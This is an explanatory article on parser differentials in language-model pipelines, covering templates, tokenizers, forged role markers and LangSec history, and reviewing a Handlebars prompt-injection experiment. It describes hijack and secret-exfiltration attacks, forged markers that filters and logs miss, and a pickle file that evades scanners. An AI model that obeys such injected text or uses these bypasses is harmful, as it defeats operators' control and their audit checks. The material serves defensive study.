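# Parser differentials in language models: when templates, tokenizers and models read the same input differently

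## How a conversation becomes the tokens a model reads

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of numbered units, called tokens, and predicts the next one. A chain of ordinary programs converts the questions people type, the files they upload and the instructions they draft into a single sequence of tokens for the model. A parser differential occurs when two components that should interpret an input identically interpret it differently. In a system built around a language model, the components are the programs in that chain and the model at its end. When two of them differ in which words they treat as instructions and which as material to work on, the operator (whoever deploys the model) can lose control of what the model does.

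In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, used the example of a hiring assistant to explain the problem to security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In a slightly fuller version of the example, the conversation has three parts. The developer's system instruction is to score CVs against a job's requirements. A recruiter asks whether a candidate deserves an interview. The software then retrieves the candidate's CV, which may contain hidden instructions to approve the candidate.

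### The application's prompt template

The application starts with the developer's instruction, the recruiter's question and the CV as strings in three separate variables, so the origin of every character is still recorded. It then inserts them into the gaps in a prompt template. A typical template puts the instruction in one message and the question and CV together in another, with a heading above the CV. The output is a short list of messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source library, lists the common roles as system, user and assistant (the model itself). Software agents add a tool role for outside data such as web pages and files.

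The role field still separates the developer's words from everything else, but the question and the CV now share the user role, with only a heading between them. A heading is ordinary text, so a candidate can type one too. An application that puts the CV in its own tool message keeps it separate from the question for one stage longer.

Some templating engines also change the characters they insert. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines Handlebars, a web development engine that by default rewrites characters that have a meaning in HTML. The engine's settings therefore determine whether punctuation in the CV reaches the later stages intact.

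### The chat template

A model takes a single sequence as input, so a small program called the chat template converts the list of messages into one sequence, in the format the model was trained on. The template puts a role marker before each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and often adds another marker where the message ends.

The markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face's guide compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models fine-tuned from the same base. Mistral's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers and puts no label before the model's replies. Zephyr's puts a speaker label on its own line before every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, according to the guide. Because models mark the same role differently, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment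 that moves identical text from one role to another, records the exact opening and closing markers of every model.

The template also adds text that no participant wrote. At the end of the hiring conversation it can append the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the recruiter's question instead of answering it. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that the template for Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, can also insert an empty reasoning block after the marker.

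This step loses the distinction between structure and content. In the list, the border between two messages was part of the data structure, so someone who could only write content couldn't move it. In the finished string, the border is a sequence of characters. If the CV contains the same sequence, the string has two identical markers, and nothing shows which one came from the template.

### The tokenizer

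The tokenizer converts the string into a list of integers, each identifying an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, which documents an earlier generation of Qwen models, lists a vocabulary of 151,646 entries. It distinguishes regular tokens, which represent text, from control tokens, which represent functions.

Most tokenizers build their regular entries by byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method from a compression algorithm so that translation systems could handle words that were not in their training data. The learning procedure splits a body of text into characters, then repeatedly counts every adjacent pair of symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It learns four merges from a toy dictionary of four words (low, lowest, newer, wider). To encode a new word,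 the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The table shows the merges applied to "lower", which is not in the dictionary. The dot marks the end of a word.

| Merge | Pieces of "lower" |
|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| r and · | l, o, w, e, r· |
| l and o | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo and w | low, e, r· |
| e and r· | low, er· |

Current tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of characters, but the principle is the same. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the process is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same tokens. That sequence is the text's canonical tokenization.

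Other token sequences can decode to the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The canonical form of "the" is the single token 1169, but tokens 83 and 258, "t" and "he", also decode to "the". The canonical form can be unintuitive, as when "Thing" becomes "T" and "hing" although the vocabulary also has "Th" and "ing". Replacing a canonical sequence with another that decodes to the same text is called retokenization, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

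Developers add special tokens to the vocabulary separately from the merging procedure and reserve them for structure, such as the start of a turn. Many role markers are special tokens. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer turns the characters of the assistant marker into one special token, number 32001. With a certain option switched on, the same characters become six ordinary tokens. Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command.

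Software can keep real markers distinct from markers typed in the CV by encoding the CV separately, as ordinary tokens only, and then adding the reserved numbers for the real markers itself. The plain string does not contain this distinction, so software that tokenizes the finished string in the default way gives both kinds of marker the same number. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes a marker typed inside a tool's output to the model as the reserved token.

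### The embedding lookup and the model

Each number now selects a row from a large table. If *E* is the table and *t* is the token's number, all the model receives about the token is the vector *E*[*t*], a list of values learned in training. GPT-2 gets one vector for "the" as token 1169 and two quite different ones for "t" and "he", and it never receives the letters. This is why *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats different segmentations of one text as different inputs.

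The embedding table usually contains no information about who wrote the text. The word "approve" gets the same vector in the developer's instruction as in the CV, provided the tokenizer segments it the same way. Some researchers have proposed separating the roles at this layer, but in an ordinary model only the nearby markers and the wording itself indicate the source.

The model then combines each vector with those before it, layer by layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers train it to give some roles priority over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order: system instructions take priority over user messages, and the model may use information from tool output but should never follow instructions in it. The instruction boundary is the intended line between text a model should obey and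 text it should use only as data. The hiring assistant, for example, should use the CV only as data.

*LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for model input, points out that even indivisible role markers affect a model only through the statistical habits it learned in training. David C goes further and argues that inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". This is right about the architecture but slightly understates the effect of training, because trained models do respond to role markers, sometimes very strongly. Still, that response is a learned habit, and no component checks it.

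Software decodes the model's answer from tokens into text. If the recruiter asks a follow-up question, that text goes through the templates and the tokenizer again, and it may become different tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this as a problem in training agents, where the trainer can end up scoring a token sequence that the model never produced, even though both sequences decode to exactly the same text. LMSYS (2026) recommends carrying the original tokens through the whole process.

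### Where two readings can diverge

The term parser differential comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which treats valid input as a formal language and checks it fully before acting on it. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, apply the term wherever two or more components of a system "fail to interpret input equivalently". Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, start from a formal model in which two parsers accept the same string but build different parse trees. They then loosen the model, because real parsers also disagree about malformed strings that both should have rejected. A differential can exist even if neither parser has a bug that anyone would notice in isolation. In a 2020 interview with USENIX, Sergey Bratus traced the danger to designers' seldom-stated assumption that every component interprets a message in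 the same way.

The hiring assistant makes that assumption at several boundaries:

- Between the prompt template and the chat format. The engine escapes characters for a web browser, but the next reader is a model with different punctuation for its structure.
- Between the chat template and the model's training, when the template writes one set of markers and the model learned another.
- Between the chat template and the tokenizer. The developer means the CV as content, and the tokenizer turns part of it into a reserved marker. A harmless relative of this is the doubled start token that Hugging Face warns about, which appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one.
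- Between two tokenizations of one text, for example when a program decodes and re-encodes it.
- Between the vocabulary and the model, where a token has a definite spelling but appeared so rarely in training that the model has hardly learned what it stands for.
- Between the marked role and the role the model infers, if the wording of the CV sounds more like a recruiter than like a document.

The definition of a parser differential fits the early boundaries better than the last two. Anyone can print and inspect a tokenizer's interpretation of its input, but a model has no parse tree, so researchers have to infer its "interpretation" from its behavior or from measurements of its internal states, both of which vary by degree.

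### Control failure, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A control failure occurs when the operator's instructions or safeguards no longer govern what the model does. If the hiring assistant recommends a weak candidate because it obeyed hidden text in the CV, that is a control failure, but if it did so because it overrated a degree, that is an ordinary mistake. Parser differentials don't always lead to control failures. The doubled start token, for example, somewhat reduces output quality but doesn't let anyone take control of the model. Control failures can also happen without a differential, such as when a user persuades a model to break its rules with a message that every program in the chain handled correctly.

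Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. In a jailbreak, a user gets past the model's safety training. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to in a March 2024 post. Under Willison's definitions, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted strings, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model.

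Ye and colleagues instead define prompt injection by authority. They classify a user's imitation of a system message to escape a policy as both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, but they don't count jailbreaks that impersonate nobody as prompt injections. Authority is the more useful test for parser differentials, because the harm usually comes from one component attributing text to a source that another component would not.

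The hidden text in the CV is an injection without a jailbreak. Approving candidates is part of the assistant's job and no safety training forbids it, so the request is wrong only because it comes from the CV.

### What filters and logs work on

Operators add checks around models, such as filters that scan incoming text for attacks and logs that staff can read afterwards. These checks often work on text, while the model works on tokens, so an input can pass a check even though the model reads something different from what was checked. Zhan and colleagues describe how a marker typed into a tool's output can reach a Qwen3 model as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones, while the request, the served text and the audit log show the same string in both cases.

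In one test on 400 cases with Llama-3.1-8B, an injected instruction wrapped in forged markers got the model to call the attacker's tool 98.2% of the time when the markers arrived as reserved tokens, but only 39.7% of the time when identical text arrived as ordinary tokens. A filter that works on the string must treat both versions the same way. It could block the marker's characters, but it would also reject innocent documents that quote them, such as a programming manual.

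Older software has failed in the same way. Android once used a Java program to verify the contents of an app package and a C++ program to extract them. Ali and Smith recount that the verifier misread a large length field as a negative number and so started reading at the wrong byte. An attacker could therefore get the verifier to approve harmless bytes while the extractor installed different ones. According to Momot and colleagues, the eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

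The nearest equivalent for a language model is to check and record the token numbers. vLLM can now return them on request, for both the prompt and the answer. Saving only the text and tokenizing it again later is a poor substitute because different serving programs can turn identical requests into substantially different tokens, as Microsoft warns in its documentation for Agent-lightning, a framework for training agents. According to the same documentation, OpenAI's public interface does not expose token numbers, so its customers have only the text.

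## The origin of the idea: two programs that read one certificate differently

The idea of a parser differential comes from *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009), a study of X.509 certificates. X.509 is the format of the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. A certificate ties a site's name to a cryptographic key. The organization that issues the certificate, called a certificate authority, signs it, and every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

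To get a certificate, a site's owner sends an authority a request containing the site's name and key. The authority checks that the applicant controls the name, most often by emailing the contact in the domain's public registration record, and then signs the certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser verifies the signature and compares the name in the certificate with the address. It doesn't repeat the authority's check, so the system is safe only if the authority's software and the browser read the same name from the same bytes.

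### One name with a zero byte in it

In X.509's encoding, each piece of data starts with a type and a length. The length marks where a string ends, so the string can contain any byte, including a zero. Many programs written in C instead treat the first zero byte as the end of a string. An attacker can exploit this difference by requesting a certificate for a single name made of a bank's address, a zero byte and a domain the attacker owns.

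1. The authority's software goes by the stated length and reads the whole string. The right-hand end of a domain name shows who owns it, so this looks like an oddly named machine inside the attacker's domain.
2. The authority emails the owner of that domain. The owner is the attacker, who approves the request.
3. The authority signs the certificate, including the zero byte.
4. The attacker diverts a customer of the bank to another server, which presents the certificate.
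5. The browser verifies the signature, which is genuine. It then reads the name as far as the zero byte, gets the bank's address and accepts the connection.

Internet Explorer and Firefox both read names this way in 2009. Kaminsky and colleagues inferred the authority's reading from OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library that a number of authorities built on. OpenSSL's command-line tool printed the whole name, but one of its functions for extracting a name stopped at the zero byte. An authority that relied on that function would have emailed the bank, and the attack would have failed.

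### Other ways to get two names from one certificate

A certificate can also contain several names. The table shows what happened to one that listed the attacker's site, then the bank's, then an asterisk, which stands for any site.

| Program | Names it used | Sites it accepted the certificate for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, as most software called it | the first | the attacker's |
| Internet Explorer | all, except a bare asterisk | the attacker's and the bank's |
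| Firefox | the last | every site |

Kaminsky and colleagues thought using every name was probably correct, since nothing limited a certificate to one. A browser could therefore follow the format and still be open to attack if the authority checked only the first name.

Programs also disagreed about which fields were names. Each field has a numeric label, and an attacker could write the label for a site name with extra leading zeros, or as a number so large that it overflowed and wrapped around to the right value. OpenSSL listed such a field as unknown, and a certificate authority would ignore it, but Internet Explorer treated it as a site name.

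Some authorities may have read OpenSSL's printed output, a line of text with slashes or commas between the fields. An applicant could type a separator and a label inside the company name, and the line would then appear to contain an extra site name unless the authority had switched on one of OpenSSL's safer output formats. A chat template creates the same problem when it flattens a list of messages into one string.

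### Input as a language

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues built a general theory on cases like these. In LangSec, a program's valid inputs form a formal language, which is a precisely defined set of strings. The code that handles input should act as a recognizer, a program that decides whether an input belongs to that set, and reject any input that doesn't.

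Programming language designers have generated parsers automatically from grammars since the 1960s, but most network programmers wrote theirs by hand. The specification of ASN.1, the notation behind X.509, was poorly suited to automatic parser generation. Sassaman and colleagues therefore expected the handwritten parsers to build different parse trees, and recommend comparing parse trees as a general way to find vulnerabilities.

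A grammar defines a language through rules for building its strings. An ambiguous grammar gives at least one string more than one structure. For example, a grammar might have two rules: a number is an expression, and two expressions with a minus sign between them are an expression. Under these rules, 8 − 3 − 2 has two structures. Grouping the first two numbers gives 3, while grouping the last two gives 7. Two programs can therefore follow this grammar and accept the same strings but compute different results.

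### When a program can compare two parsers

The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1950s, ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. This version adds the deterministic context-free class, which matters most to LangSec. The last column shows whether equivalence is decidable, meaning that some program can always tell whether two grammars of that class define the same language.

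| Class | Machine | Example | Equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed number of states | web addresses | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | adds a stack, with one possible move at each step | JSON, a data format with nested lists | yes |
| Context-free | a stack, with several possible moves at each step | palindromes | no |
| Context-sensitive | memory in proportion to the input | equal runs of a, b and c, in that order | no |
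| Recursively enumerable | a Turing machine, with unlimited memory | programs that eventually stop | no |

Sassaman and colleagues treat "unambiguous" and "deterministic" as the same thing, which isn't quite right. The usual grammar for palindromes is unambiguous, but a machine reading from left to right can't detect when it has reached the middle, so it has to try several possibilities.

For regular languages, the comparison is a finite search. If two machines with *m* and *n* states read the same input in step, they can reach at most *m* × *n* pairs of states. A program can start from the first pair, follow every possible symbol and list all the pairs it reaches. If one machine accepts and the other rejects in any of those pairs, the symbols leading to that pair form an input on which the machines disagree. Otherwise the machines are equivalent.

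A stack can grow without limit, so the list of pairs may never end. A program can still try every string in order of length, and it will eventually find a disagreement if there is one, but if there is none it will search forever. The computer scientist Géraud Sénizergues solved this problem for deterministic context-free languages with a system of deduction rules in which any two equivalent machines have a finite proof of their equivalence. A program can search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time and is certain to find one or the other. Momot and colleagues, who rely on this result, concede that software developers could hardly use it in practice.

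No such method can exist for context-free languages in general. The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops:

1. Write a finished run of the program as a string that records its memory after every step.
2. Build a context-free grammar for all the strings that are *not* a correct finished run. A single mistake is enough to disqualify a string, and a machine with a stack can guess where the mistake is and compare the two neighboring records.
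3. Compare this grammar with one that generates every possible string. They define the same language exactly when no finished run exists, which means that the program never stops.

A general method for comparing context-free grammars would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. The construction depends on guessing where the mistake is, which a deterministic machine can't do.

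### Two principles and seven mistakes

Sassaman and colleagues draw two design principles from this theory. The first is to keep the input language as simple as its purpose allows and the parser no more powerful than the language requires, because an attacker who controls the input can use any extra power. The second is that components that exchange messages must interpret them equivalently, so designers should prefer languages for which a program can check this equivalence.

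Both principles conflict with Postel's law, the internet engineering rule that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Certificates show the problem with this rule. X.509 software is supposed to use a strict form of its encoding, but real parsers accepted much looser forms, including labels padded with zeros.

Momot and colleagues later turned the theory into a list of seven mistakes that a code reviewer can look for:

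- Shotgun parsing, where checks are scattered through the processing code, so the program acts on part of an input before it discovers that the rest is invalid.
- Input-handling code with more power than the language needs.
- An input language more complex than deterministic context-free.
- Differing interpretations of one language, which is the parser differential.
- An incomplete specification.
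- A field with two purposes. In one flaw in NTP, the protocol that synchronizes computer clocks, the field that selected a key could also switch authentication off.
- Permissive processing of invalid input. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 arose because OpenSSL processed requests whose content was shorter than their stated length.

They applied the list to 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL reported between January 2015 and June 2016, and judged that avoiding these mistakes would have prevented 35 of them. They blamed shotgun parsing for 13 and the handling of invalid input for 11. The total is a rough estimate, because it rests on the judgment of LangSec's own proponents about what would have happened. They attributed none of the flaws to a language beyond deterministic context-free, even though the theory stresses that limit most.

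### Where the early claims go too far

In *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith review the mathematics that LangSec uses. Their results support the table above but undercut several broader statements.

Sassaman and colleagues claim that for complex protocols equivalence "cannot in practice be checked", even between two implementations of the same logic. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every pair of grammars, but people can still prove properties of two particular parsers. For example, EverParse, one of the tools that Lucas and colleagues list, comes with proofs that its parsers exactly reverse the code that writes the messages.

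Sassaman and colleagues also call it hopeless to validate SQL, the database query language, because newer versions can express any computation. They confuse a query's form with its behavior. Lucas and colleagues make this distinction for PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. A program can feasibly check the JavaScript's syntax, but no program can always determine whether the code will run without an error.

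Equivalence has more than one meaning. No program can always tell whether two context-free grammars accept the same strings, but a program can tell whether they produce the same parse trees, which is surprising because matching trees is the stricter requirement. It is also closer to what security needs, but it doesn't rule out every disagreement. Two parsers can share an ambiguous grammar and choose different trees for the same string. Even identical trees wouldn't have prevented the disagreement over the certificate with several names, because programs can agree on the list of names and then pick different ones.

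The largest correction concerns length fields, which state how much data follows. Momot and colleagues write that ABNF, the grammar notation used in internet standards, can easily represent length fields. They also write that Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, can stay within the limits of deterministic context-free languages. According to Lucas and colleagues, ABNF captures exactly the context-free languages, which can't express length fields, and neither Protocol Buffers nor ASN.1 is context-free.

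Any long enough string in a context-free language contains pieces that can be repeated together any number of times, and the result is still a valid string. Repeating digits in a length field multiplies the amount of data it specifies, while repeating a piece of the data only adds to it. The length and the data then no longer match, so a format whose length fields can be any size cannot be context-free. A length field of fixed size allows only finitely many messages, which a parser could in theory look up in a table, but for many formats that table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

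Of the 11 common formats that Lucas and colleagues classify, only JSON and web addresses are context-free, so LangSec's recommended limit excludes most of what software reads. In 2017, researchers introduced calc-regular languages to handle length fields, and a parser for them runs in time proportional to the length of the input. ASN.1 is calc-regular, so parsing it doesn't need the full context-sensitive power that Sassaman and colleagues thought it required.

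### Model files that pass a scanner

A problem much like the certificate one arises when people share AI models. Many people share models as pickle files, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object, and its instructions can call almost any function, so loading a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, runs scanners that look for dangerous instructions.

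A scanner checks a pickle file with one parser, and the user loads it with another. Python comes with three pickle parsers: a loader written in Python, a faster one written in C, and a disassembler that lists the instructions without executing them. The public scanners rely on the disassembler. Pickle has no official specification to judge the three parsers against.

Applegate and Kellas (2026) built a tool, described in *PickleFuzzer*, that looks for disagreements automatically. It repeats three steps:

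1. It generates a random but well-formed file, normally with up to 20 instructions, from a grammar that Applegate and Kellas wrote after studying all three parsers. It also picks random settings for text encoding and external data.
2. It runs the file through each parser. Small patches make the two loaders return the contents of their internal memory, and harmless stand-ins replace anything the file tries to import.
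3. It records a discrepancy if one parser raises an error and another doesn't, or if the two loaders finish with different contents in memory.

A week-long run produced more than 42 million files that triggered a disagreement, but these contained only 13 distinct discrepancies, all found within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs added one more. Of the 14 discrepancies, 13 were about whether a file was valid.

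Four of the 14 let a harmful file pass scanners. In each case, the disassembler stops with an error on a file that at least one loader accepts. The triggers are a number that isn't in decimal form, text in an encoding the disassembler doesn't support, a memory slot that the file fills twice, and a zero byte that makes the C loader cut a value short, much as browsers cut names short in 2009. Applegate and Kellas built a test file that used a non-decimal number. The scanner Picklescan printed a parsing error but reported no infected files, and the file then ran a system command in both loaders.

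All four attacks depend on a scanner that treats a file it can't parse as having no findings. A recognizer in LangSec's sense would reject the file, which would stop these attacks but also block some harmless models. By the time of publication, Python's developers had fixed three of the four, but not the zero byte. Without a specification, it was often unclear which parser they should change. The lecture notes *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) describe this as a general difficulty with flaws between two components, since each may be built on wrong assumptions about the other.

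An experienced code auditor spent 60 hours looking for discrepancies by hand and also found 14, of which 10 were the same. Applegate and Kellas mark one of the auditor's other four as usable against scanners too. In that case, the parsers disagree about whether a very large length is positive or negative, an error like the one in Android's package verifier. The tool never generated a number that large, so it missed this discrepancy. Like any search for counterexamples, it can't show that no disagreements remain. Cisco ran a separate tool, pickle-fuzzer, against three popular scanners and found that they shared a few similar problems.

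### Old formats and the cost of checking

The practical objection to LangSec is that few developers can choose their input language, and that checking every input completely takes a lot of work. Browsers have to read the certificates that already exist. The pickle format is just as entrenched. By March 2025, pickle model repositories on Hugging Face were getting 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier.

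For existing formats, LangSec recommends defining a safe subset and accepting nothing else. Sassaman and colleagues cite a 2005 proposal by Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson to do this for SQL. A single application usually needs only a few kinds of query, so its developers can write a small grammar for them and generate a parser from it. Sassaman and colleagues claim that this gives complete security against SQL injection, but that holds only if the subset is right and the database reads it the same way. Experience with pickle suggests that getting the subset right is hard. Some developers write their own restricted loaders, and research cited by Applegate and Kellas found insecure ones in a quarter of the projects studied.

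The complaint that validation takes too much processing is older than LangSec. Momot and colleagues quote a 1973 paper by James Morris, who considered checking the data at the start of each operation and warned that "in many cases the cost would exceed that of the useful processing". They advise validating the input fully in one place, before any other code handles it. That is harder in a large program, where data passes through many functions. In an abstract for the annual LangSec workshop (LangSec, 2026), J Peter Brady and Sean Smith acknowledge that the overhead of full validation at every function boundary deters adoption. Their tool analyzes which functions change a value, so that only changed values need to be validated again.

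The first check, where the input enters, remains, and the time it takes depends on the language. Lucas and colleagues report that this time grows in proportion to the input's length for deterministic context-free and calc-regular languages. For context-free languages in general, it can grow with the cube of the length, so an input twice as long can take eight times as long to check.

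## HTML escaping in prompt templates: the Handlebars experiments

Checking an input in full takes work, so programmers often escape it instead. Escaping rewrites every character that the next component could mistake for structure, so that the component reads it as ordinary text. This works only if the programmer knows which characters those are. The templating engine Handlebars escapes text for web browsers, even when it is building a prompt. Mohammadreza Rashidi's *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (June 2026) measures how well this escaping protects a prompt.

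### Double and triple braces

In a Handlebars template, a variable name in curly braces marks where a value will be inserted. According to Handlebars' *Expressions*, double braces make the engine escape the value first, while triple braces insert it unchanged. Handlebars' *Utility functions* lists the seven characters that escaping replaces: the ampersand, the two angle brackets, the double and single quotation marks, the backtick and the equals sign. Each becomes a code, such as `&lt;` for the left angle bracket, that a browser displays as the original character. On a web page, this prevents a visitor's comment from adding a tag that runs a script.

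If the hiring assistant's developer inserted the CV with double braces, Handlebars would escape every angle bracket in it but leave square brackets, colons and hash signs unchanged. These characters have no special meaning in the text of a web page, but some prompt formats use them to mark roles.

### Which role markers survive

Rashidi tested six styles of role marker and a control that had none. Three of the styles are ChatML, which OpenAI published in 2023, and the formats of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. The other three are XML tags, Markdown headings that name a role, and the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:". For each style, Rashidi wrote text that imitated a new turn in the conversation, escaped it, and measured the survival rate, which is the share of marker kinds that came through unchanged.

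The strings in the table are the letters "CV" wrapped in each style's punctuation, not real markers. Real ChatML and Llama-3 markers also have a vertical bar inside each angle bracket, and escaping doesn't change the bar.

| Style | Harmless string | After escaping | Real markers that survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML | `<cv_start>` | `&lt;cv_start&gt;` | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 | `<cv_header>` | `&lt;cv_header&gt;` | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |
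| XML tags | `<cv>` | `&lt;cv&gt;` | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2 | `<<CV>> [CV]` | `&lt;&lt;CV&gt;&gt; [CV]` | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Markdown headings | `### CV` | `### CV` | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Human/Assistant labels | `CV:` | `CV:` | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

A marker survives escaping exactly when it contains none of the seven characters, so anyone can calculate these rates by checking the markers against the list of characters. For headings and labels, double and triple braces produce identical text. Rashidi used a Python version of Handlebars and left the backtick off the list of rewritten characters, but none of the markers contains a backtick.

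The paper concludes that escaping leaves three of seven common styles fully exposed, but one of those is the control, which has no markers to protect. A fairer count is two styles fully exposed and one, Llama-2, partly exposed.

### Escaping for the wrong reader

MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses lists this kind of mistake as *CWE-838*, "inappropriate encoding for output context". In the entry's example, a programmer escapes a visitor's text for the body of a web page but then puts it inside a tag, as the description of a picture. The escaping function doesn't escape single quotation marks, so the visitor can use one to end the description early and add an instruction that runs a script.

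Handlebars' *Security* calls HTML escaping "context-specific" and tells developers to encode data "for its exact output context". It names JavaScript, style sheets and web addresses as places where HTML escaping isn't enough. Rashidi's argument that the documentation gives developers no hint of the problem is therefore a little unfair, but the documentation doesn't mention prompts, so developers would have to make that connection themselves.

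MITRE recommends finding out which encoding the next component requires and using it. This is difficult when that component is a language model. A browser always displays `&lt;` as an angle bracket and never treats it as the start of a tag, but a model has no such fixed rule. Its training data probably included many web pages with these codes, so it may well treat an escaped marker as a marker.

### The 5,760 trials

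To find out whether the surviving markers matter in practice, Rashidi ran attacks on four models. The 16 scenarios covered eight kinds of application, such as customer support, email sorting and translation. Each had a developer's instruction containing a secret string and an order never to reveal it, a legitimate task, and a gap for outside text. The attacker controlled only the outside text and had one of two objectives:

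- Hijack: get the model to abandon its task and print a string of the attacker's choice.
- Exfiltration: get the model to reveal the secret.

Both strings were random, so a program could detect success by searching the answer for them. Neither appeared in any answer to a prompt without an attack.

Seven styles (including the control), two objectives, two brace forms and 16 scenarios make 448 attacks. Adding 32 attack-free prompts gives 480 trials per model in each repetition, or 5,760 across four models and three repetitions. The experiment cost $1.63. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, averaged over all seven styles.

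| Model | Hijack, triple braces | Hijack, double braces | Exfiltration, triple braces | Exfiltration, double braces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of braces. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo and much easier than the older GPT-4o mini. All 672 attempts to hijack Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, though an attacker who kept rewording the attacks might succeed.

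GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were close to saturated on the hijack objective. Even without markers, they followed the injected instruction in 96% and 100% of trials with triple braces, so removing markers could hardly help. The one large drop was for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama-2 markers, from 88% to 52%. GPT-4o mini is more informative because its rates varied widely between styles:

| Style | GPT-4o mini hijack, triple braces | GPT-4o mini hijack, double braces |
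|---|---|---|
| No markers | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 88% | 88% |
| Human/Assistant labels | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 94% | 75% |

Escaping reduced the attack's success for the four styles with angle brackets and had no effect for headings and labels, as expected from the character lists. But the survival rate was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. With Llama-2 markers, the success rate fell to zero even though a third of the markers survived, while the attack still worked three times out of four with XML tags, none of which survived. The model may have recognized the escaped tags, or the instruction may have been persuasive enough without them.

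More surprisingly, forged Llama-3, Llama-2 and ChatML markers all did worse than no markers, even with triple braces. This doesn't show that forging markers backfires, because Rashidi changed the developer's markers along with the attacker's. In the Llama-3 trials, for example, the developer's instruction also had Llama-3 markers around it, which may have helped the model tell it apart from the CV or email below. Testing the attacker's instruction without markers in each style of template would have separated the two effects, but the experiment didn't include that.

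GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the clearest pattern for exfiltration. Escaping lowered its rate from 50% to 35% for Llama-3 markers and from 35% to 27% for XML tags, but did not change it for headings or labels.

### How much weight the rates can bear

The three repetitions used identical prompts, so each percentage for a single style comes from 48 trials but only 16 different prompts. All trials ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, and a model's overall success rate never varied by more than six percentage points between repetitions. Rashidi acknowledges that the significance tests treat all the trials as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

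On those tests, escaping had a statistically significant effect on hijacking GPT-3.5 Turbo (p = 0.003) and GPT-4o mini (p < 0.001), but not in the other six combinations of model and objective. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if escaping had no effect. Counting each prompt once instead of three times raises the p-values to roughly 0.08 and 0.04. Counted this way, the fall from 56% to 12% is a fall from about 9 of 16 prompts to 2 of 16, with a p-value of roughly 0.02. That would be decent evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance, but this was the largest gap among dozens.

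The study also has a single author, and none of the four models was among the most capable by June 2026. Rashidi released the code and data, so others can rerun the experiment on newer models.

The most serious limitation is how the prompts reached the models. Rashidi sent each completed template as a single user message, including the part labeled as the system's instruction. The real system message said only that the model was a helpful assistant. This affects the results in two ways:

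- The developer's instruction had no more official authority than the attacker's, which probably made the attacks easier than they would be against an application that uses the system role properly.
- The forged markers arrived as ordinary text. On a server that converts typed markers into special tokens, they would probably have had more effect, as they did in the test of Llama-3.1-8B by Zhan and colleagues.

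Rashidi mentions only the second effect and calls the results a conservative lower bound for servers of that kind. That claim is too confident, because the first effect works in the opposite direction.

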